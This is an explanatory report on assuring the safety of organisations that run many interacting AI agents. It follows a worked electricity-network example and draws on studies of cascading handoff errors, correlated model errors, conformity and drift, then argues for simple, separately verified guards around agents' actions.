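# Assuring safety when organisations run many interacting AI agents

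## AI agents in safety-critical organisations and what assurance must show

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a database or a web browser, observes the result and repeats. Some organisations now run thousands of agents that pass work to one another. Some of that work affects safety-critical systems, whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. An organisation that uses agents for such work needs assurance, which is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. Engineers have long experience assuring machines whose parts behave the same way every time, but agents vary from one run to the next, and a large group of them can behave in ways that nobody saw when testing them individually.

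### Agents, handoffs and hazards

Researchers define "agent" in several ways, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) combines elements of the existing definitions without choosing among them. The loop is the feature that matters for safety. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, excludes any system that lacks it. The study divides an agent into a language model that plans, a harness that runs the loop and turns the model's text into actions, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory.

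A company that operates an electricity network might use one of its agents to schedule next week's repairs. The agent looks up the open faults, drafts a schedule, checks it against the crews' rosters, finds that two jobs clash and tries again. A chatbot that only wrote one draft on request would not be an agent in this sense.

A *multi-agent system* is a set of agents whose actions depend on one another's outputs or on a shared environment. Suppose the network company has another agent that keeps the maintenance records, which the scheduling agent reads. A wrong entry changes the schedule, so the two agents form a system even if they never exchange a message. This is why Reid and colleagues count a shared file as a link. They also count two running copies of one agent as two agents, since each copy works from its own context. Many systems include an *orchestrator*, an agent or program that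 divides a task among other agents and combines their results.

A *handoff* is the passing of information or work from one agent to another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same institute, gives the example of a new employee, for whom the personnel department's agent has to coordinate with an IT agent that opens accounts and a finance agent that sets up pay. In the network company, the records agent might tell the scheduling agent that line 14 is out of service until Thursday. It could send this as a free-text sentence or in a form with a date field, but the sentence is easier to misread.

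A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A power line that carries current while a crew works on it is a hazard even if nobody is hurt. Hazards belong to the whole system. If a records agent marks a job as finished too early, it has made a clerical error, which becomes part of a hazard only when a person or another agent relies on the record and restores the current.

A *safety case* is a structured set of safety claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe an assurance case with the same three elements in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. The network company might claim that no agent can restore current to a line while a crew holds it. Its evidence might be 10,000 simulated switching requests in which the equipment refused every unsafe one. The argument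 would have to explain why the simulated requests resemble the ones that agents will make in service. Richard and colleagues regard the argument as the weakest element for agents, because a company can have a clear claim and many test results but no good reason to infer the claim from the results.

Reid and colleagues use "assurance" more narrowly. They define an "assurance activity" as checking that the controls around the agents work as intended. Such checks supply evidence, but a safety case needs much more than that.

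### What assurance must show

Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels from which evidence about agents can come. The model is the AI system that interprets and reasons. The agent is the model together with its memory, tools and loop. The deployed system includes all the agents, the people who work with them and the organisation around them. The safety claim has to hold for the deployed system, because that is the level at which people are harmed or kept safe.

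Good results for individual agents help, but they are not enough to show that the whole system is safe. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". An error can spread from one agent to another, and agents that share a model can fail together.

A test examines a particular version of a system under particular conditions, using the sampling points and measures the testers chose. Richard and colleagues argue that the results support a claim about the system in use only to the extent that each of these matches real operation. If the network company tests its agents during a month of calm spring weather, it needs further reason to trust them in a storm, when there are hundreds of faults and crews change plans by telephone. Memory adds a difficulty that older software mostly lacked. An agent that retains information from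 its work will, after some weeks, differ from the agent the testers examined, even though nobody has declared a change.

Introducing agents also changes the human part of the system, because it shifts who decides what and who knows what. Delegation between agents shortens the time between a failure and its consequences. Richard and colleagues write about military command, but their reasoning also applies to a power grid or a hospital because it is based on how agents work.

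### Two routes to harm

An agent may act directly on a physical system, for example by opening a circuit breaker, changing a pump's setting or moving a telephone exchange's software to other machines. These actions take effect within moments, and the dangerous commands are usually few enough for an engineer to list.

An agent may also shape the work around the physical system without touching the system itself. In the network company, one agent updates the record of which lines have crews on them, another moves a repair from Tuesday to Wednesday, and a third ranks the alarms that reach the control room. A coding agent edits the program that checks work permits. All of this looks like office work, and any harm comes when a person or machine acts on what the agents produced, perhaps weeks later. A list of dangerous commands gives little protection against such harm because the command that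 causes it may be an ordinary one.

"Our agents don't control anything dangerous" is therefore a weak defence. The research firm ADAPT reports in *How Telstra drives network leadership and product innovation with AI powered resilience* that the Australian telephone company Telstra processes around 100 million network events a day and has to work out which ones need action. Telstra used older machine-learning techniques for this, with people still overseeing the process, so the case provides little evidence about language-model agents. But it shows how much an operator's understanding of its own network depends on whatever sorts the alarms.

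Software is another indirect path. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, found that 32% of respondents worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Respondents in technology and healthcare reported this most often, followed by professional services and energy and materials. Only 47 healthcare respondents answered the question, and the survey did not establish what the home-made software does. Its uses may range from scheduling holidays to tasks that more directly affect patients or turbines.

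### How far deployment has gone

The clearest evidence that one organisation can run agents in very large numbers comes from Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. By its own count, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. Mint reported the figure in September in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives it as over 30,000. Neither report makes clear how many of these agents depended on one another's work, and they were doing research and engineering at a software company.

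The best figure for large firms in general comes from McKinsey, where Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The answers are self-reported, and "scaling" could mean a dozen agents or ten thousand.

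The trade publication IDM reports in *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* that 12% of all respondents reported agents at this stage in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing, the lowest share of the functions listed. This suggests that most agents work at some distance from machinery, but it isn't conclusive, because "IT" may mean a help desk in one company and the software behind a control room in another.

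Organisations can also run many agents without connecting them. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely designed their agents to coordinate. Coding tools were an exception, since some start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Agents belonging to different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars or code. The researchers' sources included online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. Operators of physical infrastructure might have given a different account, though it would be surprising if they were far ahead of the rest.

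In March 2026, Telstra announced a proof of concept with Red Hat, Dell and Cisco that used AI agents in the live computing environment that runs its network functions (Telstra, 2026). The system detected an unplanned outage and moved critical network applications to healthy hardware in minutes instead of hours. People make emergency calls over such networks, so faster repair could improve safety. But the account is the company's own, covers one successful demonstration, and does not report how often the system misdiagnoses faults or makes harmful repairs.

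*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a June 2026 announcement by the US Department of War, describes a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight. It does not say how many agents the network includes.

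If the description is accurate, the agents' influence is indirect, because a commander makes the decision using a picture that the agents have assembled. Defense One, in *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. Richard and colleagues respond to the launch by asking what would fulfil the promise of testing, and they answer that it depends on the supporting assurance case.

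None of these sources gives a count of the AI agents used in power control rooms, hospital wards, rail signalling or aviation. Much of the reasoning about those settings therefore has to rely on evidence from software firms, experiments and older kinds of automation, and applying that evidence elsewhere requires caution.

### One organisation in charge

Assurance is simplest when a single organisation governs every agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, says that this organisation can specify, inspect and monitor each agent, and intervene on it. Assurance is harder when several organisations place agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and harder still on the open internet, where there is no central authority. If assurance fails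 under singular governance, it is unlikely to succeed in the other two settings.

An organisation that buys agents from a supplier can remain in this setting, since Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent. But a company can leave the setting without noticing. If a repair contractor starts using its own agent to answer the network company's scheduling messages, the system now includes an agent that the company can neither inspect nor stop. Even where the company has full authority, being able to stop an agent helps only if a person or device detects the problem in time.

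### An electricity network with 1,000 agents

Suppose the invented network company runs 1,000 agents, each of which takes 200 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 is harmful. "Harmful" covers everything from a crew's wasted journey to a death. The worst hazard is energising a line while a crew is working on it.

Seen singly, the agents look excellent. At 200 actions a day, an agent takes 500 days on average to reach its 100,000th action, so a supervisor who watched one agent for a year would have a little under an even chance of seeing no harm at all. Together the agents take 200,000 actions a day, and the company can expect

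200,000 × 1/100,000 = 2

harmful actions every day, or about 730 a year. This average holds whether or not the failures are connected. Connections change the pattern: if each harmful action occurred independently, about one day in seven would pass without any, whereas failures with a common cause would bring longer quiet spells and then a bad day with many at once.

The numbers are invented, but the workload is plausible. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, which is over 1,000 a day for each of 30,000 agents, if both figures describe the same platform. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. That rate can't be compared with the invented harm rate, because the monitor may have blocked harmless decisions and missed harmful ones.

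The worst hazard could arise from a single wrong record. A crew leader reports that the first half of a job is complete, but the records agent enters the whole job as complete. The scheduling agent reads the record and releases the line, and a switching agent or a human controller restores the current. Every step after the wrong entry follows correctly from the information available. Real networks also protect crews with permits, locks and earthing, and the company must decide how far to rely on those protections, on the agents, or on its own ability to monitor the agents.

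There are four main views on how the company should assure such a system. The first is that it should put guards between the agents and the equipment. These are simple, separately verified components that block unsafe actions whatever an agent proposes. The second is that the company should make a whole-system safety case, arguing before any agent enters service that agents, people and equipment together are acceptably safe. Third, supporters of operational evidence expect any such argument to become outdated, so they want the company to keep testing it against what the agents do for as long as they run. The fourth view is that the company should use fewer agents, give them less authority and make them less dependent on one another.

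## How groups of individually reliable agents fail

Which of the four views is most convincing depends partly on how groups of agents fail. Reid and colleagues (2025) listed six failure modes for agents that work under one organisation's oversight, including mistakes that cascade from one agent to the next, messages that lose information on the way, and agents that reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. An agent that is right 99 times in 100 would count as reliable in most offices, but its one error can still cause trouble, depending on how the other agents respond.

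### From a false record to an energised line

The wrong record that could lead to the network company's worst hazard might arise while a crew is replacing insulators on line 14, first at tower 6 and then at tower 7. At ten past two the crew leader sends the message "6 finished, heading to 7." The records agent has to update the maintenance record, where each job has a single status field, either "open" or "complete". It enters "complete". The agent has handled thousands of such messages correctly, and "finished" usually does mean that the job is over. The entry doesn't include the original wording, mention tower 7 or indicate any doubt.

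The scheduling agent never sees the crew leader's message. It looks for lines that can return to service before the evening peak, finds that the job on line 14 is complete, and lists the line as available from three o'clock with the note "work confirmed complete". Nobody has confirmed the work, but the agent wrote "confirmed" because such notes usually include the word.

The switching agent has stricter instructions. Before it restores current to a line, it must check that the maintenance record lists the job as complete and the schedule lists the line as available. Both conditions hold, so it sends the command. The company meant this as a double check, but the scheduling agent took its information from the maintenance record, so both checks depend on the same record. Unless the crew's permits, locks or earthing prevent it, the line is now live with people at tower 7.

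An engineer who tested the scheduling and switching agents separately would find little to correct, and the records agent made only one ordinary mistake.

### Misread handoffs

Much of the later research on such failures uses a classification from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The classification is based on trajectories, the complete sequences of steps, tool uses and messages by which agents carry out tasks. Expert annotators read more than 150 trajectories from five multi-agent systems, most of which wrote or repaired software, and noted what went wrong until they stopped finding new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled the same trajectories independently. They agreed only slightly more than chance at first, so they rewrote the definitions. Their agreement on new trajectories then rose to 0.92 and 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect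 agreement. The rest of the collection, which held about 200 trajectories from seven systems, was annotated by a language model whose labels had matched the human ones fairly well.

Cemri and colleagues identified 14 failure modes in three groups. Flaws in system design, such as agents repeating steps or not recognising that a task is over, made up 41.8% of the failures. Breakdowns between agents made up 36.9%, and missing or poor checks made up 21.3%. Six of the systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, although the tasks differed between systems. Agents with such results were hardly reliable to begin with, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how often reliable agents will fail in these ways.

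Small lapses in communication between agents can make a task fail. In one run, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent had the app's documentation, which specified a phone number as the username, but it did not tell the supervisor. It tried the email address, failed, and asked the supervisor for the correct credentials. The supervisor did not ask what form they should take, and the task failed after several more unsuccessful logins.

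Agents ignored another agent's message in 0.17% of failures and withheld important information in 1.66%. More often, in 11.65%, an agent proceeded on a wrong assumption when it should have asked for clarification. The records agent made this kind of mistake, and a one-line reply to the crew leader would have settled the matter.

Cemri, Pan and Stoica have since reported on a collection of more than 1,600 trajectories and kept the three groups in their classification. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies the classification to systems built on two newer open models, GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which training determines how the agents collaborate. The study repeats each training run three times because the same method can produce different patterns of collaboration. A company that retrained its agents in this way after testing them could therefore end up operating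 a pattern of collaboration it had not tested.

The classification fits some organisations better than others. Cemri and colleagues mostly studied agents that shared a workspace and an orchestrator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep their own private context, which is closer to a company whose departments have built their agents separately. Step repetition, the most common failure in the earlier collection, has no counterpart in the second setting. Failing to ask for clarification becomes a more serious problem, as does departing from the specified task, which appears as "scope distortion" when one agent delegates to another. Some failures are new, such as agents never discovering a capability that another agent has.

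Even rare misreadings add up when work passes through many agents. If a job involves ten handoffs, each of them 99% likely to be correct and independent of the rest, the chance that all ten are correct is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.904.

About one job in ten will then contain a bad handoff, or about 29 a day if the network company handles 300 such jobs daily. Most of these errors will be harmless, such as sending a crew out with the wrong spare part.

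The calculation leaves out two effects. A later agent may notice an error and repair it, which would improve the result. An error may also cause further errors, because an agent that believes a job is finished will interpret the next message about it on that assumption. Richard and colleagues make a similar point about testing. They note that variation engineers have measured in single outputs behaves differently along a chain, where each output becomes the next input.

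### Errors that gain authority

The mistake about line 14 became more convincing as agents passed it along to the switching agent. They treated a hurried text message first as a status, then as a confirmation, and finally as what appeared to be two separate sources. Each agent passed on a conclusion without the evidence for it, so the next agent had no reason to doubt it.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case with the same pattern. The agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. A single case cannot show how common this is.

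Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often later agents correct earlier ones. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor who could see that answer solved the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 673 programming, logic and school-examination questions. Because the correct answers were known, Barrak could record at each stage whether an agent had corrected a wrong answer or changed a correct one to a wrong one.

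Most of the errors that remained at the end had started with the planner. Overall, repair rates ran from 1.27% to 10.01%, depending on the model and its role, and harm rates from 0.25% to 1.90%. Reviewers differed widely, which these averages don't show. When GPT-4o planned, it got about 40% of the examination questions wrong. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, only about 9% of the final answers were wrong, so the later agents had corrected most of the planner's errors.

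When the same model filled all three roles, the reviews helped much less. The following figures come from Barrak's tables. The planner's error rate is an average over every arrangement in which that model was the planner, so small differences mean little.

| Model in all three roles | Exam questions: planner wrong | Exam questions: final answer wrong | Logic questions: planner wrong | Logic questions: final answer wrong |
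|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 10.3% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 6.5% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Two more passes by the same model barely changed the error rate on the logic questions. A company that asks a model to check its own work twice may therefore record more approvals but correct few additional errors.

### Outputs that are valid alone and inconsistent together

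Somebody made a mistake in the line 14 case, but agents can also do harm when none of them has made one. Suppose that a hospital receives its power over lines 14 and 15. An agent that schedules repairs wants to take line 14 out of service on Wednesday, so it checks that line 15 will be running and books the repair. Another agent, which plans tree-cutting, wants line 15 out of service on the same day. It checks line 14 a few seconds before the repair appears in the schedule, finds that the line will be running, and books its own outage. Each plan satisfies the rule that one line must always stay in service, but together they leave the hospital on its emergency generators.

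Richard and colleagues warn that in military command, outputs that are valid for each component may conflict when combined. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) also argues, drawing on older research, that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed.

Reid and colleagues (2025) describe two causes. Agents may be wrong about what the others know or intend, as when each planner assumes that nobody else is about to take a line out. They may also have objectives that are each sensible but lead to bad results in combination. If the company judges one agent by how quickly lines return to service and another by how few hours crews spend waiting, both may push to declare jobs finished early.

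Software engineers can partly solve the problem of the two bookings by having a database process plans one at a time and recheck the rule before each. This works when somebody has written the rule down, but it doesn't prevent conflicts that nobody foresaw. Studies of agents offer little evidence of how common those conflicts are.

### False consensus

Agents can agree on a mistake because they have seen one another's answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 language models on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each model answered first alone, then in a group where six other agents had already given answers chosen by the researchers. The researchers measured how many questions each model got right alone but wrong in the group.

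When six other agents gave a wrong answer with no earlier rounds, five of the larger models lost an average of 23.5% of their correct answers. The loss rose to 31.3% when the six had been right in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer, and to 47.2% when they had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the correct answer. Weng and colleagues count all three results as conformity, but the third looks more like distrust, because the models rejected a right answer from agents with a poor record.

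Judging information by its source's past accuracy could be dangerous in the network company. A scheduling agent might accept a false entry because the records agent has been right all month. It might also ignore a true warning that a crew is still on a line because the agent that sent it has raised false alarms before.

Under immediate pressure from six wrong answers, the small model Qwen2-7B gave up 95.3% of its correct answers, while the larger Llama3.1-70B gave up 9.2%. Larger models in the same series tended to be more independent. All of the models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the averages are weak evidence about current products. Weng and colleagues also point out that agents in real use may not see other answers before giving their own. This suggests a simple precaution: each agent can commit to an answer before it sees the others' answers.

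More recent evidence shows that the problem persists. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes one forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority view collapsed, and another in which they aligned with one another and anchored on a midpoint. A supervisor who looked only at the final vote might reasonably count each agreeing agent as a separate opinion.

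### Errors with a common cause

Agents can also make the same mistake without communicating. *Correlated failures* occur together more often than independent failures would, because they share a cause. Two language models may fail together because they learned from much of the same text, because the same company made them, or because the same questions are hard for both.

Suppose that the network company adds two checking agents to its maintenance records, and that each misses 5% of false entries. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

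0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, such as a phrase in crew messages that both models misunderstand. That fifth amounts to 1% of all false entries, and both checkers miss them together. Each checker also misses another 4% independently. The share that gets past both is then about

0.01 + (0.04 × 0.04) = 0.0116, or 1.16%.

Out of 1,000 false entries, about 12 get through instead of two or three. A third checker with the same weakness would hardly help. It would nearly eliminate the independent part, but the shared 1% would remain however many such checkers were added.

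*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have matched a third of the time. In another comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% for random choice.

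Kim's 60% figure is the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not measure how often both are wrong. If two models each get 5% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions and they give the same wrong answer on 0.15%. If they are wrong on exactly the same questions, those rates are 5% and 3%. The 60% figure is consistent with either case, so it cannot replace the fifth in the calculation above.

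If a company runs two models and raises an alarm when they disagree, the alarm catches cases where both are wrong only if their answers differ. The more often the models choose the same wrong answer, the fewer of these cases the alarm catches.

Other results show more directly how often models are wrong together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in the study gave incorrect answers to 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If each model were wrong half the time, independently of the others, the expected number of such questions would be practically zero. Some of the 160 may have faulty answer keys, and some are no doubt very hard, but a hard question is itself a shared cause of error. Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, that were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer to nearly all of them.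 The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Correlated errors probably don't fully explain the vote's lower accuracy, since having many weak models also makes a vote less accurate.

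In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Forecasters of the same event always share some error, because an unexpected outcome makes all their forecasts less accurate. But the paper gives a range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Although that range comes from earlier research, the gap is wide enough to be worrying.

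These problems are worst when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and compared their verdicts with the correct ones. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. A company that estimates its agents' error rate this way will tend to get too low a figure unless it also checks a sample of the answers against the facts.

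### Drift in shared records

*Drift* is a change in behaviour during service without any declared change to the system. Drift can easily start in shared records, because agents use old entries as a guide when writing new ones.

Suppose that "complete" in the maintenance record originally meant that the crew had left and handed back its permit. Permits often arrive late, so the scheduling agent keeps querying jobs that seem finished. The records agent starts entering "complete" when the crew reports that the repair is done, which stops the queries, and these entries become examples for later ones. After some months, although nobody has changed a model, an instruction or any code, "complete" means only that the repair is done, while the switching agent still takes it to mean that the line is clear.

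Richard and colleagues also warn that an agent's objectives may shift under operational pressure. Earlier machine learning research cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor* found a similar loop in simpler systems, where a system's predictions, once in use, change the data it later receives. In 2026 Reid and colleagues added the more distant concern that communication between agents could drift until people can no longer follow it.

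The case for drift is based more on reasoning about how agents use memory than on measurement. Most experiments with groups of agents last for one task, so they will not show a change that takes months. A company can look for drift with fairly little effort by sampling recent "complete" entries and asking the crews what was true at the time.

### How far better design helps

One reasonable view is that these failures reflect immature engineering, and that most will go away once companies use better models, define handoffs properly and combine models with different weaknesses. The evidence supports much of this view.

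Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role instructions in ChatDev, a system whose agents act as the staff of a software company. Its success rate rose by 9.4% with the same model and user requests. ChatDev's existing checkers were superficial and had approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves, because they looked at whether the code compiled and had comments but did not test it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a step that checked the program against the purpose of the task, success rose by 15.6 percentage points. A comparable check on line 14 would establish whether anyone is still on the line, not just whether the status field has been filled in.

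A structured handoff replaces free text with fields that the sender must complete and the receiver can check. For line 14, the form might have separate entries for each tower, whether the crew is still on site, and whether it has returned its permit. Then the records agent could not reduce "6 finished, heading to 7" to a single word, and the switching agent could refuse any job whose permit had not been returned.

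Barrak compared simple pipelines, in which each agent received the question and the current answer and gave a new answer, with structured pipelines, in which agents had defined roles and passed on validated output in a consistent format. The most striking gain was on programming questions, where three Claude agents in a row got 61.4% right in the simple pipeline and 97.6% in the structured one. This gain probably overstates the effect of the structured handoff. Claude alone got 53.5% of these questions right, but as the planner in the structured pipelines it got about 96% right, and the planner works before any handoff. Most of the gain must therefore have come from how Barrak instructed the first agent or recorded its answers.

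In another of Barrak's arrangements, two Gemini agents passed their answer to GPT-4o in a simple pipeline, which got 71.7% of the programming questions right. Gemini alone had scored 99.2% and GPT-4o alone 69.3%, so the last agent had evidently been replacing good answers with its own. In the structured version, where GPT-4o reviewed the others' answers as a critic, accuracy was 98.4%. A clear role and format can thus keep a weaker agent from spoiling stronger agents' work.

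The benefit depended on the task. On the logic questions, the changes in Barrak's table ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.8. The best structured pipelines matched the best single model on programming and beat it by about one point on the other two sets, but structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as simple single-model baselines. All the questions were multiple choice with known answers, which a maintenance record does not have.

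*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) instead seeks reliability through redundancy and consensus. If three agents each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will err only about 0.7% of the time. The Colombian law benchmark shows how voting can fall short of this when errors are not independent. Mixing models does help in some arrangements, as Barrak's repairs of GPT-4o's plans show, although those reviewers were also stronger models. The studies of correlated errors give no reason to treat different brands as independent.

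Better models have a more complicated effect. They make fewer mistakes, and the results of Weng and colleagues suggest that larger ones stand up better to a wrong majority. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also share more of their wrong answers, even when different companies make them. Suppose that the two checkers on the maintenance records improve, so that each misses 2% of false entries where it used to miss 5%, while the share of misses with a common cause grows from a fifth to a half. Both then miss

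0.01 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0101, or 1.01%,

of false entries, compared with 1.16% before. The numbers are invented, and the real shares could be kinder. They show why a company cannot assume that checkers which are much better individually will be much better together.

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough to prevent failures, because even organisations of sophisticated people fail catastrophically when their structure is flawed. Models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody has yet repeated the full study with the strongest current ones. Their two changes to ChatDev still show that structure matters, because the model stayed the same.

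Using different models for the checks would have made no difference to the crew at tower 7, because checkers from three companies would all have read the same false entry and found nothing wrong with it. To catch the error, at least one checker would have needed information that had not passed through the records agent, such as the crew leader's original message, the state of the permit or a phone call to the crew.

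## The case for keeping AI behind simple, verified safeguards

The mistake about line 14 got past two checks because both relied on what the records agent had written. A better check would use a separate source of information, and it needn't involve a language model. Suppose the crew leader takes a key from a box at the substation before work starts, and a simple circuit stops the breaker from closing while the key is out. The circuit can't read a message or draft a schedule, but an engineer can work out everything it will do. On the first of the four views, safety should rest on devices like this one.

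### Understanding the parts that matter

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have long experience of assessing software for critical systems, state this view most fully in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They want a safety claim to depend only on parts that engineers understand almost completely, including what each part does, how and why it does it, and in what environment. They consider this infeasible for machine learning. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a network does well on its examples, and nobody can then explain in enough detail why it will do well on a new case.

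Testing can't make up for the missing understanding when failures have to be extremely rare. An airliner's critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion flight hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Aircraft makers avoid this by also examining the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no faults can expect about ten further hours without failure for each hour of successful testing. Engineers have no comparable starting confidence in an AI component.

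Repairing each failure as it appears is not enough either. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only 1% of those in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI to resemble the second system. At 200,000 actions a day, the network company's agents would need almost 14 years to reach a billion actions.

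The rival approach is to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning and guardrails inside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare this to the fox guarding the henhouse. An internal guardrail relies on the same model whose errors it is supposed to catch. Bloomfield and Rushby also worry that better models will tempt companies to remove their external checks.

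They think the two approaches can be combined. Companies differ in how much their safety arguments rely on the AI's own good behaviour, and the strictest don't rely on it at all. Even then, a well-trained model helps because the guard has to intervene less often.

They also argue, less convincingly, that language models will inevitably fail often because they lack any explicit model of the world. Researchers dispute this, and language models have improved a great deal since the 2025 revision of the report. But the case for guards doesn't depend on this argument. Even if a model understood electricity networks extremely well, the company would have no way to show that the model makes a fatal mistake less than once in a billion hours.

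### The parts of a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays within a set region of airspace. The AI is the complex controller, which plans the route and may use any method. A monitor, here an ordinary navigation system, uses the drone's position to check a stated safety condition, that the drone is inside the boundary. A simple fallback, here an ordinary guidance system, can turn the drone back. The design also needs a rule for switching from the AI to the fallback.

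The switching rule is easy to get wrong. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres a second, and the fallback needs one second to take over and another 80 metres to turn. The switch must happen at least 100 metres before the boundary, because switching only when the drone crosses it would be too late to prevent the violation. The rule must also specify when the AI gets control back, or the drone may immediately head for the boundary again.

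The safety claim for the drone depends on the monitor, the fallback and the switch, none of which contains AI. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard must detect pedestrians, and the best way to do that is usually with another AI system. Engineers can then verify the guard's logic but not the information about the road that the logic relies on. A guard without AI can still trigger emergency braking, but it will brake late, abruptly and sometimes unnecessarily.

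Safeguards are most useful where checking a result is much simpler than producing it, and where a few outside measurements show whether the system is safe. For example, a nuclear plant can protect its reactor by measuring flows, temperatures, pressures and nuclear activity, without knowing in detail what is happening in the core.

Nuclear plants also combine guards with less certain protections. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. The network company could similarly place AI checkers between its agents and the key circuit. The checkers might make some of the same mistakes as the agents, but they would still catch many errors,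 and the crew's safety would depend on the key circuit.

### Rules for agents' actions

A language-model agent acts through tools, so a company can place a guard between the agent and each dangerous tool. When the switching agent proposes to close the breaker on line 14, a small conventional program receives the name of the tool and the line number. It ignores the agent's reasons and evaluates a formal rule:

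close line L only if keys out for L = 0, and earths on L = 0, and both readings are under 5 seconds old.

If the rule holds, the program sends the command. If the rule fails or the program can't get a fresh reading, it refuses, leaves the line dead and calls a human controller. With a crew at tower 7, the key is out, so the program refuses even though the maintenance record is marked "complete" and the schedule is marked "confirmed".

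The same approach works for some plans. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that conventional analysis tools can check schedules, designs and program code, and that if a verified tool accepts the result, it doesn't matter how an AI system produced it. For the hospital that depends on lines 14 and 15, a program could calculate which lines will be in service during each hour of the coming month and reject any schedule that leaves the hospital with neither.

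Language models can also help write the rules. A model translates a requirement from ordinary English into formal notation, a verification tool reports errors, and the model revises the translation until the tool accepts it. The tool may find contradictions, but a person still has to confirm that the rule expresses what the engineers meant.

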